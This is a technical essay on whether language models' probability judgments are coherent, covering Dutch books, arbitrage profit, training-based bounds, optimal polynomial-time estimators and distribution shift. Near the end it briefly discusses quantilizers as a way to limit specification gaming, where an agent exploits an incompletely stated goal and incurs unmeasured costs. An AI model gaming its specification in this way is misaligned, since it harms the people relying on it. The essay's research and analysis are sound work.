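# Average-case and worst-case coherence in the probability judgments of learned models

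## What does it mean for a model's probabilities to be coherent, and who picks the questions?

A probability judgment is the number between 0 and 1 that a model gives when someone asks how likely a statement is to be true. A set of these judgments is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce them all. People ask language models for probabilities about natural disasters, the economy and their own lives, usually one question at a time. The model computes each answer separately, and nothing in that procedure makes the answers coherent.

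Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give a small example of incoherent probabilities in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They showed a language model sixty daily returns of an unnamed stock, scaled to a standard deviation of one, and asked in separate sessions where a future day's return would fall. The model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The last range combines the first two, so its probability should be 0.7833. We can't tell from these numbers which of the three is wrong, but we know that at least one is, even before the market opens.

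Questions like these form a linked set, which is a group of questions whose answers are logically related. Whether a model is coherent depends on which linked sets it is given, and therefore on who chooses the questions.

### The axioms and the bets

For finitely many statements, the laws of probability reduce to three, which Finger (2019) states for logical formulas in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*. A probability lies between 0 and 1. A statement that is true in every possible case has probability 1. If two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. These laws imply that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1.

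A world is a combination of true and false values for the statements that logic allows. The example of the stock's return has three worlds: the return falls in the lower range, in the upper range, or in neither. A probability distribution spreads a total weight of 1 over the worlds, and the probability of a statement is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. Judgments are coherent exactly when some probability distribution reproduces them all.

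Checking only a few stated probabilities at a time against the probability axioms can miss a contradiction. In Finger's example, a doctor believes that every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, while each gene appears in 60% of patients in the data. This gives a probability of 1 for each of the three statements of the form "this gene or that one is present", and 0.6 for each gene. Any five of these six judgments are coherent, but all six together are not, because patients would have an average of 1.8 of the genes when the doctor's hypothesis implies at least 2. A test of local coherence, which checks at most k questions at a time, would therefore miss the contradiction at k = 5.

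The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected coherence to betting in 1931. Each judgment acts as a price, so a model that gives a statement probability 0.40 will buy or sell, at 0.40 each and in any quantity, tickets that pay 1 if the statement is true. A Dutch book is a combination of such bets that loses the model money in every world. In the version of de Finetti's theorem that *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) gives for a finite list of events, the stated probabilities extend to a probability measure if and only if no Dutch book against them exists.

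Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, gives a short proof that if some distribution reproduces every price, no Dutch book is possible. Under that distribution each bet has an expected profit of zero, so every combination of bets does too, and a quantity that averages zero cannot be positive in every world. The proof of the converse is geometric. The coherent lists of prices form a convex body whose corners are the worlds. If a list lies outside the body, a flat surface separates the two, and its coefficients are the stakes of a Dutch book. *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) credits de Finetti with this reading of coherence in terms of separating surfaces.

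The bets here are a way to measure coherence. No one trades with the model, and whether a sure loss on paper matters in practice is a separate question.

### Arbitrage profit

The theorem classifies judgments as coherent or incoherent. To compare models, we also need a violation, a number that is 0 for coherent judgments and grows as judgments become less coherent. The main violation used here is the arbitrage profit, which is the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor can guarantee against the stated probabilities.

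Write $p_i$ for the judgment on statement $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if statement $i$ is true in world $j$ and 0 if it is false. A bettor puts a stake $b_i$ on each statement, with a negative stake for a bet against it. The arbitrage profit is

$$V(p)=\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

The inner minimum is the profit in the bettor's worst world. Without the cap on total stakes, a bettor could double the profit by doubling every stake. The whole expression is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard solvers can solve quickly if the list of worlds is not too long.

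The same number has a second meaning:

$$V(p)=\min_{\pi}\ \max_i\ \big|(M\pi)_i-p_i\big|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over distributions on the worlds and $(M\pi)_i$ is the probability that $\pi$ gives to statement $i$. In words, the arbitrage profit equals the largest single gap between the stated numbers and the nearest coherent ones. Andrews and Sarkar prove it from linear-programming duality, and Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, has a similar short proof of what was already a known equivalence.

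The argument treats betting as a game between the bettor and an opponent called Nature, who chooses a distribution over worlds instead of a single world. This does not help Nature, because the bettor's worst average profit over worlds is no lower than the profit in the worst world. Profit is linear in the stakes and linear in the distribution, so by the minimax theorem it makes no difference who moves first. If Nature moves first, the bettor sees the gap between price and probability on each statement and does best by putting the entire one-unit stake on the statement with the widest gap. Nature therefore picks the distribution that makes the widest gap as small as possible.

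The stock example shows both meanings. Rounded, the judgments are 0.40 and 0.38 for the two exclusive ranges and 0.82 for their union. The union is priced 0.04 above the sum of its parts, so the bettor buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the union.

| Bet | Lower range occurs | Upper range occurs | Neither occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy ⅓ of the lower range at 0.40 | +0.2000 | −0.1333 | −0.1333 |
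| Buy ⅓ of the upper range at 0.38 | −0.1267 | +0.2067 | −0.1267 |
| Sell ⅓ of the union at 0.82 | −0.0600 | −0.0600 | +0.2733 |
| Total | +0.0133 | +0.0133 | +0.0133 |

The profit is 0.04/3, or about 0.0133, whatever happens. For the second meaning, we find the nearest coherent numbers. The three judgments have to close a gap of 0.04, and the largest change is smallest when they share it equally. Each therefore moves by about 0.0133, which raises the two parts to 0.4133 and 0.3933 and lowers the union to 0.8067. The model's unrounded answers give a profit of 0.0111. Rounding to two decimals shifts a judgment by at most 0.005, so it can shift the arbitrage profit by no more than that, which is too little to account for either figure.

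The measure ignores how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1, which matters for rare events. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 for a statement and its negation add up to 1.10, while 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.90. Both sums are off by 0.10, and both pairs have an arbitrage profit of 0.05. The second pair seems worse, though, because 0.89 implies that the negation has about a one-in-nine chance, while the model's direct answer is one in a hundred. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) object to linear measures for this reason in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They instead use a betting market with logarithmic prices, which gives the first pair a score of about 0.010 and the second about 0.057. Both measures are zero for coherent judgments, but scores on one can't be compared with scores on the other.

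### Coherent, accurate, calibrated

Coherence is different from accuracy and calibration. Accuracy is how close the probabilities are to what happens. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about 70% of the statements given a probability of 0.7 should come true.

As an example of coherence alone, Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's answers all come from one distribution, so no bettor can build a Dutch book against them, but they are badly wrong and badly calibrated.

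Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an example of a predictor that is calibrated but not coherent. The event it predicts happens half the time. The predictor answers 1 or 0 to "will it happen?" and is always right, but it always answers 0.5 to "will it fail to happen?" Each answer matches its frequency, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated on each question. Yet the two answers always sum to 1.5 or 0.5 instead of 1, which allows an arbitrage profit of 0.25, and the answers to the second question are no more accurate than a coin flip.

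A model can be accurate without being coherent or calibrated. In a desert town where it never rains, a model might assign a probability of 0.97 each day to the next day being dry and 0.01 to it being wet. Its squared errors are tiny. But the probabilities are incoherent because they sum to 0.98, and miscalibrated because the statements given 0.97 always come true.

Highly accurate judgments are also close to coherent. The truth is one of the worlds, so the distance from the judgments to the nearest coherent numbers is at most their distance to the truth. If a model's every answer in a linked set is within 0.03 of the truth, the arbitrage profit on that set is at most 0.03. Coherence puts no similar limit on how far the judgments are from the truth, which is why Andrews insists that coherence is not sufficient for good behaviour.

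Kato proves that if each answer is calibrated given its own value, then the average answers are coherent, though the individual ones need not be. The documentation for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, described it as calibrated but advised users not to expect its answers to separate questions to satisfy arithmetic identities. Kato notes that these two statements need not conflict. But if the answers to a question and its negation sum to 1.19 *on average*, we can tell without seeing any outcomes that the answers to at least one of them are miscalibrated.

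### A distribution over sets

Kato also proves that a single answer to a question that is neither certain nor impossible can never show that a model is incoherent. An answer of 0.8 to "will it happen?" is coherent by itself, and so is 0.8 to "will it fail to happen?", but together they allow an arbitrage profit of 0.3. It therefore makes no sense to ask what fraction of a model's answers are coherent. The question distribution, whether for training, testing or use, has to be a distribution over sets of linked questions.

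A distribution over single questions does not determine a distribution over combinations of them, so somebody has to decide which questions to combine. Paleka and colleagues build their tests by joining forecasting questions with "and", "or" and "given that". To avoid combinations like SpaceX's valuation given growth in Sri Lanka's rice harvest, they had a language model score 2,000 candidates for relevance and kept the top 200 for each type of check. This is a sensible way to study ordinary questions, but it also removes many of the odd ones on which a model might do worst.

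The set also includes the elicitation format, meaning the wording, language, context and answer form of a request. Dragonevskiy counts the same statement asked in two formats as a linked pair whose probabilities must be equal. But Andrews would test coherence only within a fixed role, since it is not clear that a model playing two different forecasters should give the same probabilities in both roles.

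### The questioners

Write $V_f(S)$ for the arbitrage profit of a model $f$ on a linked set $S$, and $D$ for the question distribution. Average-case and worst-case coherence put different operators in front of the same violation:

$$\text{average case: }\ \mathbb{E}_{S\sim D}\,[V_f(S)]\le\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: }\ \max_{S} V_f(S)\le\varepsilon.$$

A bound on the worst-case violation also bounds the average violation for every $D$, but the worst case can be far larger than the average. For example, if a model has an arbitrage profit of 0.3 on one linked set in a million and 0 on the rest, its average violation is 0.0000003 and its worst-case violation is 0.3. How much the bad set matters depends on the questioner, meaning whoever or whatever selects the questions.

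The weakest questioner draws linked sets from a fixed distribution, the same one in use as in training or testing. Its draws don't depend on the model, and about one in a million will be the bad set.

The next questioner draws from a changed distribution $D'$, as when users move to new topics or a company uses the model for a new purpose. The density ratio measures this shift as how many times more likely a linked set is under $D'$ than under $D$. Without a limit on the ratio, this questioner is as strong as any, since $D'$ could put all its weight on the one set where the model's probabilities are incoherent.

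An efficient adversary may study the model's answers and search for a linked set that is incoherent, but it has limited computing power, which usually means running time polynomial in the size of the problem. *Logical Induction* (2016) uses this restriction to define a standard of rational belief, under which no efficiently computable trader may exploit the stated prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents the same criterion as a Dutch book argument with computable bookies. The criterion applies to trading over an unending sequence of prices, so it does not quite bound $V_f(S)$ for each set. Dragonevskiy instead restricts the bettor to bets on at most k statements, and the guaranteed profit cannot fall as k rises. Even with unlimited computing power, that bettor could miss the incoherence in the doctor's six judgments at k = 5.

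An unlimited adversary finds the maximum, however long the search takes.

The classical theory assumes this last opponent. De Finetti's bookmaker of 1931 posts the prices and suffers the loss, but in much of the later literature, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the "bookie" picks the bets. In both versions, one side commits to probabilities, and the other side sees them and then chooses any finite collection of events and any stakes. The first side can be made to lose if its probabilities are incoherent on even one such collection, so de Finetti's standard is worst-case coherence with $\varepsilon = 0$.

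De Finetti attached a condition to the loss. In Maggis's translation, the incoherent bookmaker loses "as far as his opponent will be able to exploit his mistake". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kennedy and Chihara made a similar point in 1979, that incoherent odds may go unexploited when making a book against them requires knowing a very complicated logical truth.

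## Why would training make a predictor coherent on average?

Training can make a model coherent on average as a by-product of lowering its average error on examples, even though the usual error measures score each answer separately and contain no term for coherence. The answers with the lowest average error are the true conditional probabilities, which are coherent because they all come from one distribution. A model whose answers are close to these on most questions must therefore be nearly coherent on most questions.

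When the uncertainty comes from missing information, a few lines of algebra turn this into a bound. Deriving a bound takes more work when the answer is already fixed but the model lacks the time to compute it, as with many mathematical questions.

### Excess error limits the violation

Take a statement such as "it will rain tomorrow", and let $y$ be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Let $x$ be everything the model has to go on, and $\eta(x)$ the probability of rain given $x$. The average squared error of the model's answer $f(x)$ splits into two parts:

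$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-\eta(x))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta(x)-y)^2\big].$$

The split works because $y$ averages to $\eta(x)$ for any fixed $x$, which makes the cross term vanish. The first part is the excess error, which is zero only if the model outputs $\eta(x)$ for every $x$, except possibly on a set of probability zero. The second part is the randomness left in the weather once we know $x$, and no predictor can reduce it.

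Now ask the same model about the negation, "it will not rain tomorrow", and call its answer $\bar f(x)$. The best answer is $1-\eta(x)$. Write $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ for the excess errors on the two questions and $G$ for the amount by which the two answers miss a sum of 1. Then

$$G=f+\bar f-1=(f-\eta)+\big(\bar f-(1-\eta)\big),\qquad \mathbb{E}[G^2]\le 2(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2),$$

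because $(a+b)^2$ is never more than $2a^2+2b^2$. So if we measure the violation by the gap $G$, its expected square is at most twice the sum of the two excess errors. The arbitrage profit on such a pair is $|G|/2$, so its expected square is at most half the sum.

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.52 to a fair coin landing heads and 0.52 to it not landing heads. Its expected squared error on each question is 0.2504, compared with 0.25 for an answer of 0.5, so each excess error is 0.0004. The two answers sum to 1.04, a gap of 0.04 from 1. The squared gap is 0.0016, which equals the bound because both answers are too high by the same amount. Answers of 0.52 and 0.48 would have the same excess errors but would sum to 1.

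The example also shows that training penalizes incoherence only weakly. An arbitrage profit of 0.02 adds 0.0004 to an error of about 0.25, an increase of less than 0.2%. Because the excess error grows with the square of the profit, guaranteeing an average profit ten times smaller requires an excess error a hundred times smaller.

The argument extends to any set of linked questions. The true conditional probabilities are coherent, so the arbitrage profit can't exceed the largest gap between them and the model's answers. The expected square of the profit is therefore at most the sum of the excess errors over the set. This bound gets loose for large sets. With a hundred questions and an excess error of 0.0004 on each, the sum is 0.04, which allows an average profit of up to 0.2.

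Language models usually train on the log loss instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what occurred. With natural logarithms, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average squared distance between the answers and the true probabilities is at most half the excess log loss. The expected squared gap for a statement and its negation is therefore at most $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$, where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are now the excess log losses on the two.

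### What the bound assumes

Both excess errors have to be small, and training controls them only on the kinds of questions in the training data. Suppose 99% of the training questions have the form "will it happen?" and 1% have the form "will it fail to happen?". The overall excess error could then be 0.0004 even if the excess error on the second form were 0.04, which would mean that answers to those questions were typically off by 0.2. All the questions in the linked set, including those people rarely ask, therefore need to be typical of the training questions.

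Calibration alone does not make a predictor coherent. Kato's calibrated but incoherent predictor has an excess error of 0.25 on the question it always answers with 0.5, because it ignores information it could have used.

The other assumption, which is easier to overlook, is that the choice of question does not depend on the truth. An archive about banks, half of which failed, could violate this assumption. When a bank failed, 80% of the questions about it are "did the bank fail?" and 20% are "did the bank survive?". When a bank survived, the shares are reversed. The right answer to each form of question is then "yes" 80% of the time. A model with no other information minimizes squared error by giving 0.8 to both questions. Its excess error is zero, but its answers sum to 1.6 and the arbitrage profit is 0.3.

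The algebra is still valid in this example, but its starting assumption is false. The wording of the question is evidence about the answer, so the best answers to the two questions don't sum to 1. This is plausibly true of real text to some degree, since people don't choose what to write about at random.

### When the truth is too costly to compute

A question like "is this number prime?" raises a different difficulty. The number determines the answer, so the true conditional probability is 0 or 1. A model that can't do the computation has a large excess error whatever sensible estimate it gives, which makes the bound useless.

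Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, illustrates the problem with a licence plate. A car passes with the number 7614829, and a friend who is plainly guessing offers 10:1 odds that the number is composite. Near a number $N$, about one integer in $\ln N$ is prime, which gives this number a 6.3% chance of being prime. You can see that it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so you multiply by $2\times\frac{3}{2}\times\frac{5}{4}$ and get about 24% (Kosoy rounds and gets 22%). The bet breaks even at a probability of 1/11, or about 9%, so you accept. You lose, because $7614829=271\times 28099$, but 24% was still a reasonable estimate for someone with a few seconds to think.

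*New paper* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of this work, uses the term "logical uncertainty" for such cases. Kosoy proposes judging an estimate against what other fast algorithms could achieve, instead of against the truth.

The definition needs a distribution $D_k$ over questions for each size $k$, and a function $y(x)$ that gives the true answer to question $x$. An estimator $f$ has to run in time polynomial in $k$. It is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other polynomial-time estimator $h$,

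$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k}\big[(f(x)-y(x))^2\big]\le \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k}\big[(h(x)-y(x))^2\big]+\varepsilon(k),$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $k$. Kosoy also allows other standards of smallness. Some allowance is unavoidable, because a rival can always store the right answers to finitely many questions. Ordinary average-case complexity asks for exactly right answers on most inputs, whereas here the error may stay large as long as no fast rival does noticeably better.

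Licence plates are only an illustration, since a polynomial-time test for primality exists and an optimal estimator would soon answer 0 or 1. Kosoy uses one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, to construct a case where real uncertainty remains. The predictor sees $F(u)$ and $r$, where $u$ and $r$ are random strings of bits and $F$ is a one-to-one one-way function. It must estimate the probability that $u$ and $r$ both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. $F(u)$ and $r$ determine the answer, but by a theorem of Goldreich and Levin no fast algorithm can guess it noticeably better than a coin toss. Kosoy proves that the constant answer ½ is an optimal estimator. Giving ½ to the statement and ½ to its negation is perfectly coherent, although the earlier bound would allow a squared gap as large as 1.

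A commenter on *A complexity theoretic approach to logical uncertainty (Draft)*, which concerns the same kind of predictor, worried that the strictest version of the class might contain no interesting nontrivial problems. The one-way example is only a partial answer, because it assumes that one-way functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved, and because it is an artificial problem with a constant solution.

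### Using the violation as the test

The useful property of an optimal estimator is that no efficient test correlates with its remaining error. A test $T$ is any quickly computable function of the question and the estimator's answer. Suppose some test does correlate with the error, so that $\mathbb{E}[(f-y)T]=c$ with $c$ not zero. Then we can build a rival that answers $f-sT$ for some fixed number $s$. Its squared error differs from that of $f$ by

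$$-2sc+s^2\,\mathbb{E}[T^2].$$

The best choice is $s=c/\mathbb{E}[T^2]$, which lowers the error by $c^2/\mathbb{E}[T^2]$. If no fast rival can lower the error by more than $\varepsilon$, then $c^2\le\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[T^2]$. Kosoy proves the general version, under a mild condition that lets the rival store $s$ precisely enough, and also proves the converse, that the estimator is optimal if no efficient test correlates with the error. Similarly, in geometry, the line from a point to the nearest point on a plane is perpendicular to every direction in the plane. Multicalibration and logical induction impose related conditions on a predictor.

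Coherence follows once we choose the violation itself as the test. Take two events that exclude each other, such as "this number has exactly two prime factors" and "this number has exactly three", and their union. For every number the true answers satisfy $y_U=y_1+y_2$. Let $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_U$ be estimators for the three questions, and let $G=f_U-f_1-f_2$. Computing $G$ takes three fast computations and a subtraction, so it is an efficient test. The true answers cancel, which leaves

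$$\mathbb{E}[G^2]=\mathbb{E}[G(f_U-y_U)]-\mathbb{E}[G(f_1-y_1)]-\mathbb{E}[G(f_2-y_2)].$$

Each term on the right is the correlation of one estimator's error with the test $G$, and so is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[G^2]}$ in size. Adding the three and dividing by $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[G^2]}$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[G^2]\le 9\varepsilon.$$

The arbitrage profit never exceeds $|G|$, and it is $|G|/3$ when the answers aren't close to 0 or 1. For a statement and its negation, the same steps give $4\varepsilon$, which is the earlier bound $2(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)$ with equal errors. However, $\varepsilon$ now measures how far the estimator falls short of its best fast rival instead of the truth.

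The result also implies that a model that is incoherent on average could be made more accurate. If $\mathbb{E}[G^2]$ is 0.0036, a typical gap of 0.06, then for at least one of the three questions we could lower the squared error by at least 0.0004 by asking the model all three and shifting its answer to that one by a fixed multiple of the gap.

Training may not find this improvement. The rival has to answer three questions to improve one answer, so it needs about three times the computation. Tripling the computation keeps it within polynomial time, but a neural network of fixed size may lack the capacity for the correction. Even if the network has the capacity, gradient descent, which adjusts it in small steps, is not guaranteed to find the correction. The derivation gives a reason to expect a real model to be coherent on common questions, but the size of the remaining violation has to be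 measured.

### Compound statements

With the two events and their union, all three questions were about the same number. In ordinary use one model answers many different questions, some of which contain others. Let $f$ be an optimal estimator for formulas built with "and", "or" and "not" from simpler sentences. We would like

$$f(\varphi)=f(\varphi\wedge\psi)+f(\varphi\wedge\neg\psi)$$

to hold approximately, because $\varphi$ is true either together with $\psi$ or without it.

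Kosoy's approach gives this on average over pairs $(\varphi,\psi)$, under two conditions on how the pairs arise. First, the three formulas that come from a pair must all be typical of the distribution on which $f$ is optimal, which is the familiar condition about training. Second, given only the question $\varphi\wedge\psi$, a fast algorithm must be able to draw a pair $(\varphi,\psi)$ with the right probabilities from among those that could have produced it. The same must hold for $\varphi\wedge\neg\psi$ and for $\varphi$ alone.

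Otherwise, the estimator's answers can be incoherent, as the licence plate example shows. Let $\varphi$ be "7614829 is composite" and $\psi$ be "7614829 is divisible by 271", and give the estimator only enough time for a few divisions. It assigns 0.76 to $\varphi$ alone. The compound question $\varphi\wedge\psi$ mentions 271, so the estimator can try that division and answer 1, and it answers 0 to $\varphi\wedge\neg\psi$. These two answers should sum to the probability of $\varphi$, but they sum to 1 instead of 0.76, which allows an arbitrage profit of 0.12. Each answer is the best available in the time, but only the compound questions tell the estimator which divisor to try.

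If composite numbers are paired with their true factors, sampling $\psi$ from $\varphi$ requires finding a factor, which is hard. If $\psi$ instead names a candidate divisor at random, it is easy to sample from $\varphi$, and a helpful $\psi$ comes up no more often than by chance. The proof relies on being able to sample $\psi$ from $\varphi$ in this way. Suppose a rival algorithm that is given the whole pair could do better than $f$, which is given only $\varphi$. Then a fast algorithm could take $\varphi$, sample $\psi$, run the rival on the pair, and do better than $f$ given $\varphi$ alone, which contradicts the optimality of $f$. So $f$ remains optimal on pairs. The estimates for the two parts then add up to an optimal estimate for the whole, and any two optimal estimates for the same question are close on average.

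Kosoy's counterexample uses the one-way function $F$. Someone who sees $u$ can compute the answer exactly, with an error of 0, while the optimal answer for someone who sees only $F(u)$ is ½, with an error of ¼. Recovering $u$ from $F(u)$ is assumed to be infeasible. The theorem's conditions are demanding for questions that people write, since people often add a clause because it is informative. The theorem does not establish which natural distributions of formulas, if any, satisfy these conditions.

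### Other laws of probability, and whether the estimators exist

Kosoy also proves versions of several other laws, including that optimal estimators are calibrated. Among the questions where the estimator's answer lies between $a$ and $b$, the share of true statements also lies between $a$ and $b$, up to an error of $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the probability of getting an answer in that range. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, this error bound is 0.02 for a range that contains a quarter of the answers and 0.1 for a range that contains one in a hundred. For a range that contains one in ten thousand, the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

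The derivation above relied on additivity, which Kosoy states as a theorem about optimal predictors. A predictor is optimal for an event, in this sense, if no efficient test correlates with its errors. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are optimal for two exclusive events, respectively, then $f_1+f_2$ is optimal for their union.

Dividing an optimal estimate for "A and B" by one for B gives an optimal estimate for A on the questions where B is true. Conversely, multiplying an optimal estimate for A on those questions by one for B gives an optimal estimate for "A and B". The allowance for error grows as B gets rarer, and if B holds on 1% of questions, it is a hundred times larger than if B always held.

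These results matter only if optimal estimators exist. Kosoy's first existence theorem shows that they do for every problem of this kind, provided the estimator may consult an advice string. This is extra information that depends on the size of the question and the time available, and it may be very hard or even impossible to compute. The advice is the best short program for the task. The theorem also uses a looser standard for what counts as small. More time can only lower the best program's error, which can't fall below zero, so a long enough range of time budgets must include many at which a polynomially larger budget would reduce the error only slightly. By this standard, a problem that takes somewhat more than polynomial time can count as fully solved.

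The second existence theorem is closer to machine learning. Suppose we can generate questions together with answers that are right on average, even if noisy. Then an estimator can draw a batch of these examples, run every sufficiently short program on them for a limited time, pick the program with the lowest squared error and apply it to the new question. Kosoy proves that this estimator is optimal under the same looser standard, and that it requires no advice beyond what the generator of examples requires. This is a form of training that uses brute-force search over programs instead of gradient descent.

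Some problems have no optimal estimator without advice. In Kosoy's examples, every question of a given size has the same answer, so one stored bit would answer all the questions of that size. An estimator that is optimal without advice must also do about as well as any estimator that stores a fixed number of bits, so it would have to be nearly perfect on these problems. If no fast algorithm without advice can be nearly perfect on them, they have no optimal estimator without advice.

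### Rare questions

If two estimators are both optimal, meaning that no efficient test correlates with their errors, then the average squared difference between their answers is small, by Kosoy's uniqueness theorem. This lets us speak of *the* probability for a reasoner with limited time. But that probability is unique only on average over the question distribution, so the answers to rare questions are almost unconstrained.

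An optimal estimator can still be incoherent on rare questions. Changing its answers to 1 on some easily recognised set of questions with total probability $\delta$ raises the average squared error by at most $\delta$, so if $\delta$ is negligible, the new estimator is still optimal. If the set contains both a statement and its negation, the new estimator gives 1 to each, which allows an arbitrage profit of 0.5, the maximum for a pair. Even the concrete bound from the coin example, an expected squared gap of 0.0016, allows the largest possible gap on one pair in 625. Kosoy notes that the theorem suggests the estimator's values are meaningless on questions that have probability zero in training.

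There is one exception, for questions that a fast algorithm can't distinguish from the usual ones. Suppose we build an estimator only for questions where some condition B holds, and then use it on questions where B fails. If an optimal estimator of B's probability never gives a value close to zero, so that B's failure is hard to detect, then any two optimal estimators for the B-questions also agree on average over the whole distribution, including the questions where B is false. Kosoy describes the answers as meaningful replies to "what if" questions about false assumptions. The exception doesn't cover questions that are easy to recognize as unusual.

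### Two authors and one statement

The discussion so far has assumed that the training target is the truth, but a language model first trains to predict what somebody wrote. Dragonevskiy proves that, because of this difference, a model that exactly minimizes the usual loss can be incoherent, however much data there is.

The theorem assumes a corpus with two authors who contribute equally. Author 1 always asserts a certain statement and author 2 always denies it, so each is consistent. They also differ in style. Author 1 writes in the first of two styles with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, and author 2 writes in the second style with that probability, where $\rho$ measures how much the style reveals about the author. For $\rho=0.6$ that probability is 0.8, and a corpus of 1,000 documents looks like this:

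| | Formal style | Casual style |
|---|---|---|
| Author 1, asserts the statement | 400 | 100 |
| Author 2, denies the statement | 100 | 400 |
| Share of documents that assert it | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The log loss is lowest when the model reproduces these shares, so the model gives the statement a probability of 0.8 after a formal prompt and 0.2 after a casual one. A bettor can buy a ticket on the statement at 0.2 in the casual format and sell one at 0.8 in the formal format. The payouts cancel whether the statement is true or false, so the bettor keeps 0.6. Dragonevskiy gives this figure, $\rho$, as the profit, counting one full ticket on each side. The arbitrage profit per unit staked is half that, 0.3.

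Training rewards giving the same statement different probabilities in the two styles. The answers 0.8 and 0.2 have an average log loss of about 0.50, while answering 0.5 in both styles would be coherent but have a loss of about 0.69. More data or a larger model would only bring the answers closer to 0.8 and 0.2. The judgments are coherent within each style. After a formal prompt, for example, the statement gets 0.8 and its negation 0.2. Any weighted average of coherent judgments on such statements is also coherent. The loss has no term comparing one statement across two contexts, so Dragonevskiy concludes that only adding such a term can remove the difference.

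The excess error is zero here for a reason similar to the one in the bank archive example. The context carries information about the target, so the best answers in the two contexts differ, whereas the earlier bound assumed that the best answers to the linked questions were coherent with one another.

One objection is that the model is not being irrational, because style in this corpus is evidence about who is writing, and a good forecaster uses evidence. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that the demand for equal prices applies only to formats that the model's deployer has declared equivalent. A user who asks a question picks the style freely, and that choice is not evidence about whether the statement is true. The training loss contains no information about which formats are supposed to be equivalent. On this view, the defect is a mismatch between training, which rewards imitating the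 corpus's writers, and use, where people want the assistant's own assessment.

The reply seems right, but it makes the model's coherence depend on what the number is a probability of. The answers 0.8 and 0.2 are incoherent if they are probabilities that the statement is true, but coherent if they are probabilities that the present writer will assert it, because the two prompts then concern different events. Andrews's proposal to test coherence only within a fixed role would also allow the difference if the two styles count as two roles. The theorem is about training on text alone, and later training that rewards correct answers could shrink the difference. Dragonevskiy's measurements address how large it is in actual models.

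## What does an average bound still guarantee when the questions shift or are chosen?

Suppose a model's average violation over a question distribution $D$ is 0.01, where the violation is again the arbitrage profit, between 0 and 1. It reaches 1 only if the model gives probability 0 to a logically certain statement or 1 to a logically impossible one.

Very different models can have an average violation of 0.01. An "even" model has a violation of 0.01 on every linked set, while a "concentrated" model has a violation of 1 on 1% of the sets and 0 on the rest. A guarantee that uses only the average has to hold for both, so the concentrated model limits how strong it can be.

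If the questions still come from $D$, Markov's inequality limits how many sets can be bad. Sets with a violation of at least $t$ add at least $t$ times their probability to the average, and the other sets can't subtract anything, so

$$\Pr_{S\sim D}[V(S)\ge t]\le \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[V]}{t}.$$

If the average violation is 0.01, at most 10% of linked sets can have a violation of 0.1 or more, at most 2% can have one of 0.5 or more, and at most 1% can have one of 1 or more. The concentrated model reaches the 1% limit, and a model with a violation of 0.1 on a tenth of the sets and 0 on the rest reaches the 10% limit.

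### Shifts with a limited density ratio

Now let the questions come from a changed distribution $D'$, and write $w(S)=D'(S)/D(S)$ for the density ratio. If the ratio never exceeds $W$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{D'}[V]=\sum_S D(S)\,w(S)\,V(S)\le W\,\mathbb{E}_D[V].$$

A ratio of at most 5 therefore keeps the average violation at or below 0.05. By Markov's inequality, at most half of the new sets could have a violation of 0.1 or more.

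The bound is tight. If the concentrated model's bad sets come up five times as often, they make up 5% of the questions and its average is exactly 0.05. The even model's average would stay at 0.01.

A limit on the ratio is a stronger assumption than it sounds. Suppose medical questions rise from 2% of the total to 10%. The ratio is 5 for every medical question only if the mix of medical questions stays the same. If all medical questions are now about rare diseases, which used to be the subject of one in a hundred medical questions, the ratio for those is 500.

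The same inequality appears in work on AI agents. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a set of demonstrations by a stated goal and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that no action becomes more than $1/q$ times likelier than in the demonstrations. If the stated goal omits a nonnegative cost that averages at most $k$ in the demonstrations, the agent's expected cost is at most $k/q$. Carey also restates Taylor's result that, for any strategy, some cost function makes the expected cost reach $k$ times the largest ratio of an action's probability under the strategy to its probability in the demonstrations. If the strategy ever takes an action that the demonstrations never contain, the expected cost has no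 limit.

The same reasoning applies when someone chooses the questions. If a questioner ranks linked sets by how suspicious they look and asks sets drawn at random from the top fifth, the density ratio is at most 5. The average violation they find then can't exceed 0.05, however good the ranking is. If they draw only from the top hundredth, the ratio can reach 100 and the bound rises to 1, which guarantees nothing.

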